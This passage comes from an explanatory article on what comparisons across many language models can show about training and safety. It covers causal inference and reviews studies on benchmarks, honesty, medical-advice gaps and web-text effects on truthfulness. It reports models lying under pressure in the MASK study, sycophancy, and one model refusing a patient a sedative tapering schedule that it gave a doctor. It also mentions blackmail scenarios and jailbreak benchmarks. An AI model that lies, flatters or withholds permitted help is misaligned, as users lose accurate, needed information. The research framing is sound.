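# What comparisons across AI models can explain about training and safety

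## What is being compared, and what is causal opacity?

AI safety researchers often compare many existing language models to find out whether the way a model was made affects how it behaves. For example, they might ask whether models are less truthful when more of their training text comes from the web. A researcher can study this without training a model, by collecting what developers have published about a few dozen models, giving each one the same truthfulness test, and checking whether scores fall as the share of web text rises.

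A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the parameters until the network is good at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, which may include web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. During post-training, developers give it that further training by training it on examples of good answers, adjusting it towards answers that people prefer, or rewarding it for results.

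Any recorded property of this history can serve as a training feature, such as the amount of computation, the mix of data or the type of post-training. A safety outcome is a measured behaviour that someone considers relevant to safety, such as truthfulness, the rate of harmful answers, or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). That judgement may come from a later reader. For example, in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied the capabilities of 92 open base models and state that safety was not their focus. One of their findings was that web data was associated with lower truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

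For each model, Liu and colleagues had the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, what they could learn about the proportions of web text, code and books, some details of the architecture, and the test scores. None of these data describe what the web text did to the network. Perhaps web pages contain many false statements and the network stored them as facts. Or perhaps the network also stored the correct facts, but learned that casual web prose tends to repeat popular myths, so it repeats them when a question is casually worded. Either explanation would produce the same downward slope. The obvious remedy for the first problem is to remove false pages, while post-training that leaves the stored facts alone might fix the second.

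Four letters keep these things apart. Let X be the training feature, here the share of web text. Let Y be the behaviour, here truthfulness. M stands for whatever changes inside the model because of X and in turn changes Y. C is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y that can make them vary together even if X does nothing. The year of release could play that part, because developers' habits in mixing data change over time and so do many other habits that affect test scores. As a diagram:

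X → M → Y, with C → X and C → Y.

How much C matters depends on which models a researcher compares. A model family is a group of models that share a developer, data, a base model or a training recipe. Research on scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data, has traditionally stayed within one family, where most other choices stay fixed while size varies. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) contrasts this with its own approach, which fits curves across many families and relies more on their published benchmark scores than on computation. Comparing across families adds many more models and much more variety in X, but almost everything else varies too.

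### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* associates with seeing, doing and imagining. The web-text question takes a different form at each level.

At the level of association, the question is how truthful models with a given share of web text tend to be. In symbols, this is P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that X happens to have the value x. We can answer this directly from the spreadsheet, and the answer helps us guess the score of a new model from the same population of developers if we know its data mix.

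At the level of intervention, the question is how truthful models would be if someone set the share of web text to x. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that the value is chosen rather than merely observed. In the note's example, a shop owner wants to know what would happen if they doubled a price. Past sales figures are not enough to answer this, because customers would react to the new price. Similarly, a developer that used a lot of web text because it had little else probably differed from other developers in other ways too, and a researcher who sets the share by design keeps those differences out of the comparison. The difference between P(Y | do(X = 80%)) and P(Y | do(X = 40%)) is the total effect of that change in X, through all causal paths. Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and say that causal claims need experimental validation, so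 they also ran a few small training experiments.

The counterfactual level concerns a single case. If a model trained on 80 per cent web text repeated a certain myth, the counterfactual question is whether that same model would have answered correctly had the share been 40 per cent. This is written with P(Yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have come out a certain way under x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. An average effect does not answer this question, since web text could lower truthfulness in general even if this model would have repeated the myth anyway. In medicine, nobody can treat a patient and then go back and leave the same patient untreated. A developer can get somewhat closer by rerunning the training from the same random starting point with a different mix of text. But a new mix also changes which passages the network is trained on and when, so one rerun could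 not separate the effect of the mix from luck.

An answer at a higher level also answers the questions below it, but the reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) states a theorem that, roughly, data from one level virtually always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Suppose ten models from 2020 were trained on data that was 80 per cent web text and got 30 per cent of the questions right, while ten models from 2024 were trained on data that was 40 per cent web text and got 45 per cent right. The change in web text may have caused the whole 15-point gap, or it may have caused none of it because developers in 2024 did other things better. The data from these twenty models would look the same in both cases, and so would data from another twenty from the same two years. Training a model on the 2020 recipe with only 40 per cent web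 text would distinguish the two cases, because its score should be near 45 per cent if web text caused the whole gap and near 30 per cent if it caused none.

M appears in none of the three expressions. The imagined experiment on the 2020 recipe would show whether web text lowers the score, but not whether the network had stored falsehoods or picked up a manner of speaking. *Causal Inference* (2025), a statistical review of three formal frameworks, also treats mechanistic questions as somewhat different from the interventional questions it addresses, and it leaves out a family of models that deals with mechanistic questions. Even a counterfactual question can be answered without M. The answer requires equations for how Y depends on its causes, but such an equation can relate Y directly to X and omit everything between them.

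Researchers can also study M itself, and then all three levels apply again. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go through them for refusal, a model's declining to comply with a harmful request. Finding that the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, predict refusal is an association. Altering the activations and watching the refusal rate change is an intervention. Asking which alteration would have made the model refuse a particular prompt, when someone had talked it out of refusing, is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues hold that a successful alteration shows that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but does not justify a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

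### Causal opacity

Causal opacity means knowing that a cause affects an outcome without having observed the process that connects them. In the notation above, a researcher knows that changing X changes Y but has not observed M. Opacity comes in degrees, since a researcher may have found only part of the path. The term describes a problem long familiar in medicine and the social sciences, where a treatment or policy can have a well-established effect that nobody can explain.

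In research on cultural evolution, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the phrase in a related way, for traditions whose steps have no obvious purpose to the people who follow them. His example in Nautilus is manioc, a root that can slowly poison people who eat it without careful preparation. People in the Americas have prepared it safely for thousands of years using a traditional procedure whose steps are "causally opaque" to anyone learning it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* adds a practical danger: people who cannot see what a step is for may drop it as useless. Henrich's cooks may not know that the procedure affects their health at all, whereas a researcher who compares models knows that two things are linked but not how. The danger still applies to a developer who knows that a certain way of filtering data makes models safer but not why, because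 the developer cannot tell which part of the filter is responsible.

Confounding is a separate problem from causal opacity, though the two often appear in the same study. If a confounder C may be at work, we don't know whether X affects Y at all. Joshi and colleagues note that a correlation between A and B is consistent with A causing B and equally consistent with a confounder causing both. Causal opacity in the full sense begins once that doubt is resolved. A well-run experiment that randomly assigns the share of web text removes the confounding but leaves the opacity unchanged. Conversely, a team may understand in detail how web text led one network into error and still not know whether web text or year of release explains the slope across 92 models.

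Secrecy is a separate matter. Developers often don't disclose the make-up of their training data, and Liu and colleagues note that relatively few release the full pretraining corpus, which left them with missing values for many models. In that case, outsiders lack X. Publishing the data would give them X but not M. The developer's own staff already have X, and they too may not know how the data produced the behaviour.

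The concept closest to causal opacity is the general difficulty of reading neural networks. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which deals with how victims of harmful AI systems could prove their case, points out that even a system's creators, with access to the code, data and trained parameters, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Both works are about a finished system and its decisions. Causal opacity instead concerns the relation between how developers trained a model and how it behaves, and it depends on the evidence a study has collected. Even if every network were easy to read, a spreadsheet of web-text shares and test scores would not include M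 until somebody examined the networks. A perfect reading of the finished network would show the result of training but not the steps that led to it. M is hard to observe largely because networks are hard to read, which is perhaps why people confuse that difficulty with causal opacity.

The definition in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* also allows that a person can understand how X and Y are related without fully understanding the mechanism. By that definition, a sound estimate of the total effect is enough to make a system somewhat less opaque. Philosophers disagree about whether such an estimate also counts as an explanation.

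### Two designs

Historians and sociologists have long argued about how to infer causes from records, and their distinctions fit research on AI models fairly well. *Causality and History* (Ermakoff, 2019) divides causal inquiry in the historical social sciences into three kinds. Morphological inquiry uses descriptive techniques to look for patterns in how phenomena are arranged. Variable-centred inquiry looks for associations among categories. Genetic inquiry identifies the processes by which something emerges or is produced.

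Some work on language models is also morphological. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark scores vary along two main axes, one for general language ability and one for coding. This describes the shape of the data, which alone does not identify a cause. Most comparisons across models, however, are variable-centred, meaning that a researcher describes many models by the same few variables and looks for associations among them, as in the web-text question.

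Ermakoff writes that work of this kind assumes that its categories have explanatory relevance before the analysis begins, and that each category means the same thing in every case. Neither assumption is safe with language models. Liu and colleagues sorted training data into web, code, books, reference and academic text because papers tend to describe data at that level of detail. This is a sensible way to get a large sample, but it means that the choice of variable depended on what papers usually document. If truthfulness depends on, say, the proportion of pages that repeat medical myths, then "web" is a rough stand-in for that proportion, which the dataset doesn't record.

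Developers can use the same label for different data, which undermines the assumption that a label means the same thing for every model. For one developer, "web text" may be a raw crawl of millions of sites, and for another, a small, heavily filtered selection of educational pages. Researchers record both as a percentage, so the fitted slope is a kind of average over different types of data. They can guard against some of this by narrowing the sample. Liu and colleagues included only base models that developers had pretrained from scratch, without post-training, so that TruthfulQA scores would not reflect pretraining data for one model and post-training for another. This made the models more comparable but left out the ones most people use, which have been through post-training.

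A case-study design follows one or very few models, training runs or events in detail. It is the closest equivalent in AI research to Ermakoff's genetic inquiry. Researchers can save copies of a network at intervals during training, find the point at which it starts to repeat a myth, check what text it had recently met, and examine what changed inside it around that time. This may let them identify M, but they can't tell from a single history whether the next model would develop the same way. The parallel with historical work is also inexact. Some case studies only describe what a model did, without tracing a process. And unlike historians, laboratories with enough computing power can rerun the history with one thing changed.

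## What have comparisons across models found about training and safety?

Researchers who compare the safety of many models can use only the training features that outsiders can learn. Training compute is the easiest to learn, because researchers can estimate it from a model's number of parameters and training tokens. Post-training probably affects behavior at least as much, but developers disclose less about it, so researchers use rough substitutes, such as a model's generation, its size relative to the developer's other models, or an outsider's impression of how much safety training it has had.

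### Safety benchmarks and general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

They started with 26 chat models, which had all been through post-training, and twelve tests of ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly large model for the time, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters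 scored −7.56. This score captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve columns, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

Next they collected the models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark they computed the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, a measure that uses only the order of the models. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, where 100% means that both scores rank the models in the same order and −100% means that they rank them in opposite orders. Finally they repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate. Compute is a feature of the training itself, whereas the capability score summarises what training produced.

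| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as rated by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
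| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing by stereotype | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting computed strings of text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less ruthless play in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
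| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, chemical security | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate more strongly with general ability than the ability tests typically do with one another. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low, including those for MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%) and the jailbreaks (−42.8%), although both are further from zero than 40%. They wanted to know whether more ability would raise a safety score, so they could treat negative correlations like low ones. As evidence about whether scale goes with safe behaviour, however, −49.9% is a moderate negative association,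 meaning that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

The design of the test largely explains the misuse figures. WMDP consists of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. Models with more general knowledge also know more about these subjects, so they get worse safety scores.

With calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, we can see exactly how ability gets into a safety score. A calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers that it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Across chat models, one common measure of this, the Brier score, correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated only 20.1%. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and p(c) the share of answers at that confidence that are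 right. Then

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

The left term is the square of the calibration error, and the right term depends on accuracy. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated. The formula therefore produces a correlation between accuracy and the score, regardless of how developers trained the models.

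In the sycophancy comparison, chat models trained with more compute tended to agree with users more. Post-training may explain part of this, since developers that spend more on pretraining may also do more to please users. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation with capability (−65.6%) in base models, which have had no such training. The comparison doesn't show what else contributes.

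Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general ability and compute. They also write that developers could raise scores on many of them by scaling up pretraining. Correlations alone cannot establish this, though it is very plausible for tests of knowledge. The table's two columns also cannot separate compute from ability, because compute and ability rank the models almost identically (their correlation was 96.5% among base models). Ren and colleagues do not infer that more capable models are safer overall, because such models also have more hazardous knowledge. They recommend that anyone publishing a safety benchmark also report its correlation with ability.

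### Honesty and compute

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to truthfulness in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They argue that tests such as TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct, rather than honesty, meaning whether the model states what it believes. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

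Each of their 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The researchers first put the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. Another language model extracts the answer given in each response. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts the belief it expressed in its neutral answers, the statement counts as a lie, and the honesty score is 1 − P(lie). The automatic procedure agreed with the team's hand labels in 86.4% of cases in a sample of 150.

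Lying rates for ten prominent models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to hold more correct beliefs but contradict their beliefs more often.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues infer that differences in honesty probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), and not only from what models learn in pretraining. Their comparison has no variable for design or fine-tuning, so they reach this conclusion by elimination, though it may well be true. The scoring method could also explain part of the negative correlation. A model with no consistent belief about the poverty rate cannot lie about it, so it receives full credit. Small models presumably have fewer settled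 beliefs, so large models could score lower partly because they have more beliefs to contradict. Restricting the comparison to facts on which every model holds a belief would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Predictions registered in advance

A researcher who looks through a table of correlations after collecting the data can think of an explanation for almost any pattern. Registration guards against this by having the researcher write down the prediction and the test beforehand.

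In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) registered a prediction that the gap between the medical advice a model gives doctors and the advice it gives patients would grow with the intensity of its safety training. The benchmark contains 22 pairs of clinical questions, each with a patient's version and a doctor's version. In one pair, a patient's psychiatrist has retired, ten days of a sedative remain, and stopping suddenly is dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one to a psychiatrist who described the same case. Gringras scored omissions in each answer from 0 to 4 and subtracted the doctor's score from the patient's, so a positive gap means the model left out more for the patient.

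Nobody outside the developers can measure that intensity. Gringras ranked six models by it before testing them, using public information about how developers had trained them on human or AI feedback. He later left out GPT-5.2, as his registration provided, because many of its answers to doctors came back empty. Five models remained:

| Model | Registered rank, least to most safety training | Gap | Rank of gap | Squared difference in rank |
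|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0.38 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. According to Gringras, a correlation across five models would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. Swapping one pair of neighbours in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation to 0.90, so the test could hardly have detected anything short of perfect agreement between the two rankings.

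The result also does not show that safety training makes no difference. Gringras tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero (within 0.30 on either side) to count as no relation. That test failed too, and its interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, which leaves room for a strong relation in either direction. Five models are too few to settle much, as the exclusion of GPT-5.2 illustrates. When its empty answers are left out, its gap is 0.41 over 17 pairs. Including it with that gap would raise the correlation from 0.10 to about 0.49, still far from significant.

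Adding more models would not fix the weak measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the scores behind the gaps in the table, including scores for its own answers. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, Opus's gap shrank to 0.06 and Llama 4's grew to 0.83. Llama 4 also did badly with doctors, so its gap may have little to do with withholding. The training feature is a rank based on public statements, so it may reflect how much a developer says about safety as much as what it does. Gringras acknowledges not having observed the training signals themselves, and says a direct test would be to change the reward used in training and observe what happens.

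In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 49 models from eight families in conversations where a simulated user wants emotional support. They used a language model to score qualities such as restraint in giving advice on a scale from 1 to 10. They recorded ten hypotheses internally before scoring the relevant data, so outsiders can't verify the timing.

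Huang and colleagues predicted that restraint in giving advice would jump in the middle of the range of sizes a developer offers for one generation of a model, for example between the mini and standard versions of GPT-5.4. They measured the jump with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 when neither tends to be higher and 1 when the larger model's score always is. Even the more lenient version of the prediction required a value of at least 0.50. The values were 0.050 for GPT-5.4, 0.210 for Qwen3.5, 0.403 for Claude 4.5 and 0.111 for Gemini 2.5, so the prediction failed in all four families. (Huang and colleagues call these closed families, although elsewhere they list a Qwen3.5 model as open.) These results are evidence against a large jump at those points in the range, but all four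 values are positive, so larger models may still show somewhat more restraint.

Huang and colleagues also wrongly predicted that scores for handling signs of a crisis, such as talk of suicide, would jump between the smallest tiers of models. Scores in those tiers were already near the top, which they attribute to refusal training that they think teaches even the smallest models to pass. But their scoring rules also give 10 by default to any conversation without a crisis, which would push every model's score towards the maximum regardless of its training.

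Six of the ten hypotheses failed, two succeeded, one was partly supported, and one was deferred. Looking back over the data, Huang and colleagues found that a different quality, how well a reply matches the user's emotional tone, did jump in all four families, at a different point in each. They label this finding exploratory. They also illustrate jumps of at least 0.50 with examples of 0.371 and 0.049, both of which fall below that threshold.

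Huang and colleagues also compared generation with size across 15 Qwen models, which spanned four generations and a roughly hundredfold range of parameter counts. The quality of support correlated 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with parameter count. They interpret "generation" as the post-training recipe and advise developers to fix this behaviour through alignment and data. But a new generation can also differ in pretraining data and architecture, so the label covers many training features at once. Newer models were not always better, since restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI had trained too hard for helpfulness.

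### Reasoning training

Many recent models have had reasoning training, a form of post-training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. One way to study its effect on safety is to compare a reasoning model with a sibling that lacks it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that grows as governments name new risks, does this with two DeepSeek models. The reasoning model, R1, scored 0.48 and its non-reasoning sibling, V3.2, scored slightly higher at 0.52, where higher is safer. On the MASK items, however, R1 lied in 42.9% of cases, compared with 53.5% for V3, an earlier non-reasoning sibling. The first result counts slightly against reasoning training and the second in its favour, though the two tests measure different things.

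This problem initially misled Huang and colleagues. They found that three reasoning models, including R1, scored about two points lower on emotional support than their siblings, and concluded that reasoning was the cause. But siblings differ in more than reasoning. V3.2, for instance, came out after R1, so DeepSeek had more time to improve it in other ways. The researchers withdrew their conclusion after testing 11 models with reasoning switched on and off, comparing each model with itself. With reasoning on, none scored significantly worse, three scored significantly better, and the average change was 0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.57.

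Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids the differences between sibling models, but the model keeps the parameters that reasoning training gave it even with reasoning off. If that training had altered the model's manner in every mode, both settings would show the change and the comparison would miss it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of using the reasoning mode, but it provides little evidence about the effects of training for it.

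### The 2024 correlations in newer models

The 2024 sample included models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which developers have since replaced. The 87.3% figure in the MASK study suggests that the link between scale and factual accuracy has held up in later work. In early tests on TruthfulQA, however, larger models did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with even larger models.

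The newer results on behaviour are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a measure of ability and compared it with several safety scores, at first for models released in 2024 and 2025. How often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios correlated −0.44 with ability across 21 models, but only −0.16 once the sample had grown to 40. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated +0.34 with ability across 41 models, whereas the 2024 study found correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. The sign may have changed because developers now train their more capable models harder against jailbreaks, but neither study recorded such training, and they used different attacks and measures of ability. Among models from the same developer, Wang and colleagues found correlations near zero, which suggests that differences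 between developers account for much of the overall pattern.

Their audit also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

The choice of formula mattered here too, as it did for calibration. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in the audit, asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of the records it flags that are actually unsafe. F1 correlated +0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, while the share of harmless records that the model correctly passed, calculated from the same answers, correlated only +0.16. F1 also rewards a model for calling every record unsafe. A model that does this scores 2π/(1 +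 π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that fraction is 52.7%, so the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid answers scored lower than this, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety in areas such as cybersecurity and their LMArena ratings, which it used as a measure of general ability. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues had used votes from the same platform as a safety outcome instead, classing Chatbot Arena as a benchmark of alignment.

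Scores for the newest commercial models may not describe the trained models at all. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, entirely because filters on the developers' servers blocked the prompts before the models could process them. Models that did process the prompts scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Plotting all these scores against training compute could make the effect of a filter look like a benefit of scale.

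## What did a regression over 92 models show about web data and truthfulness?

Liu and colleagues studied 92 open base models, which have no server-side filters or post-training, so their study is a good place to look for an effect of pretraining data. But there are several steps between the records and the finding about web data, and some of them change what the finding means.

### Describing and predicting the models

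The models date from 2019 to 2024 and range from under 20 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one, Liu and colleagues recorded details of the architecture and whatever the developer had documented about the training data. Many developers don't document their data mix, so the researchers also sampled text from the models. They gave each model only the marker that opens a document, let it continue, and repeated this 5,000 to 10,000 times. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the results into web, code, books, reference and academic text. For example, a celebrity news item about the singer Gwen Stefani from Llama 2 70B counted as web-like, and a reading exercise about cinema ticket prices from Qwen2 72B counted as reference-like. To check the sorting, a human annotator labelled 258 texts from real training datasets and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85.8% of them.

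The researchers used boosted decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these features. A decision tree sorts models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters, and predicts the same score for every model in the same group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

With up to 100 trees and only 92 models, such a predictor can come close to memorising the scores, so a small error on the models used for fitting means little. Cross-validation avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees on two of them and predicted the scores in the third, then rotated the groups until every model had a prediction from trees fitted without it. If sᵢ is the real score of model i and ŝᵢ the predicted one, the mean error over N models is

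(|s₁ − ŝ₁| + … + |s_N − ŝ_N|) / N.

For TruthfulQA the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The median score of the models used for fitting | 3.72 |
| A log-linear formula with parameters and training tokens | 3.40 |
| Trees with parameters and training tokens only | 2.75 |
| Trees with further features added | 2.29 |

Guessing the median score works fairly well for TruthfulQA because base models score close together on it. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same guess is off by about 12 points. Scale also predicts TruthfulQA scores poorly, and a standard scaling formula explained only 29% of their variance, the lowest figure for any of the benchmarks, compared with 85% for a test of school mathematics. The extra features reduced the error by about 17%, or 0.46 points, which is roughly four of TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

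Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds, compared the errors each time, and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ for this improvement. Such a small value means that the gain doesn't depend on the choice of seeds. But every repetition used the same 92 models, so the p-value is only weak evidence that the gain would appear in a new set of models. Some of the gain may also come from how the researchers chose the extra features. They added whichever one reduced the error most, and they don't describe keeping any models out of that search. With another software package for boosted trees, the error with all features was 2.61 in a single run. Changing the software therefore changed the error by 0.32 points, almost as much as adding the extra features did.

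### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find which features the trees relied on, since the error of 2.29 points can't show this. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for one model and the average prediction.

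Suppose the average predicted score is 40. For a certain model, the prediction becomes 42 if we take only its size into account, 37 if we take only its share of web-like text into account, and 38 if we use both. (These numbers are invented.) Starting with size, size contributes +2 and web-like text then contributes −4. Starting with web-like text, it contributes −3 and size then contributes +1. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so size gets +1.5 and web-like text gets −3.5. Together they make −2, exactly the distance from 40 to 38. For p features, the value of feature i is

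φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the prediction based on S alone.

In the TruthfulQA predictor, a large share of web-like text in a model's training data lowered the predicted score. This result describes how the fitted trees make predictions, and an unrecorded confounder could produce the same Shapley values.

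In the paper's abstract, "web data" refers to the share of web-like text that a model *generates*. The search for useful features for TruthfulQA did not select the documented share of web data. Besides model size and training tokens, it selected web-like output, the documented share of English, the type of layer normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside a network), and two measures of the generated language.

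Liu and colleagues tested whether generated text is a fair stand-in for training data, using models trained on three open datasets. The web share of a model's output correlated 0.917 with the web share of its training data, while for books the correlation was only 0.374. The web correlation is high, but three datasets gave only three training mixes to compare, however many models were involved.

Using a model's output as a stand-in for its training data may even help with the problem that developers label very different data as web text. A model trained on selected educational pages would probably write something closer to a textbook, which GPT-4o-mini would class as reference text whatever the documentation called the data. But output also depends on things other than the data mix, such as how well the model has learned it and which texts came last in training. Developers also can't directly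 set how web-like a model's output is. Like truthfulness, it results from training, so the regression mainly shows that the two behaviours go together. Any conclusion about the training data needs separate evidence.

### Training models to check the result

To look for that evidence, Liu and colleagues trained three 460-million-parameter models on data that was 30%, 50% or 90% web text. They kept the other sources in fixed proportion to one another, so cutting web text from 90% to 30% meant using seven times as much of each other source. All other settings were identical. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, but they had planned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) for a run about ten times as long.

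They expected that differences in accuracy might be too small to be significant in such small models, so they added a finer measure, the margin loss. For each question, this is the length-adjusted log probability of the most probable false answer minus that of the most probable true answer, so lower is better.

| Share of web text | Accuracy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.86% | 0.2363 |
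| 50% | 28.40% | 0.2342 |
| 90% | 28.03% | 0.2462 |

As predicted, accuracy fell as the share of web text rose, and the loss was worst at 90%. However, the loss was slightly better at 50% than at 30%. Liu and colleagues report this exception and conclude that the runs largely validated their predictions, but they call the evidence preliminary.

The evidence on truthfulness may be too weak to call even preliminary. The three models' accuracy scores span 0.83 points, or about seven questions. For a score near 28% on 817 questions, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 817), or about 1.6 points. All three models answered the same questions, so the error in the differences between them could be smaller, but calculating it would require their individual answers. The published configuration lists a single random seed, so we also don't know how much two runs on the same mix would differ. Three scores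 that differed only by luck would fall in the predicted order one time in six. The researchers also introduced another measure because accuracy might be too coarse, and on that measure the models did not fall in the predicted order.

The margin losses are also all positive, so on average each network gave the most likely false answer a higher probability than the most likely true one, by a factor of about e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 per token. These were weak models early in training, and web text might affect a larger model trained to completion quite differently. A good next step would be to run each mix several times with different seeds.

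### Limits and publication bias

Liu and colleagues acknowledge many of these reservations, including that they had few large models (only six of the 92 exceed 50 billion parameters, all from Meta or the Qwen team). Some sizes and data mixes are overrepresented, developers choose which models to release, and data preferences have changed over time. Tree-based regressions also cannot extrapolate beyond the model sizes in the sample. The features leave out most details of how developers ran the optimisation, and the sample excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A larger question is whether an association found in a selected sample of models with shared ancestry reflects an effect of training at all.

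The researchers tested for one kind of publication bias. Developers are more likely to release a model with an unusual design if it does well, and noisy estimates are more likely to look impressive. For each design choice, such as a way of encoding word positions, the researchers estimated its effect on about six benchmarks while controlling for model size and training tokens. They then regressed the estimates on their standard errors to predict the effect if an estimate had no error. The corrected advantages they highlight were small, between 1.5 and 3.4 points. This check covered only architecture, and nobody has made a similar correction for the web-text finding. No correction can recover data mixes that developers tried but never reported.

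### Three ways web text could lower truthfulness

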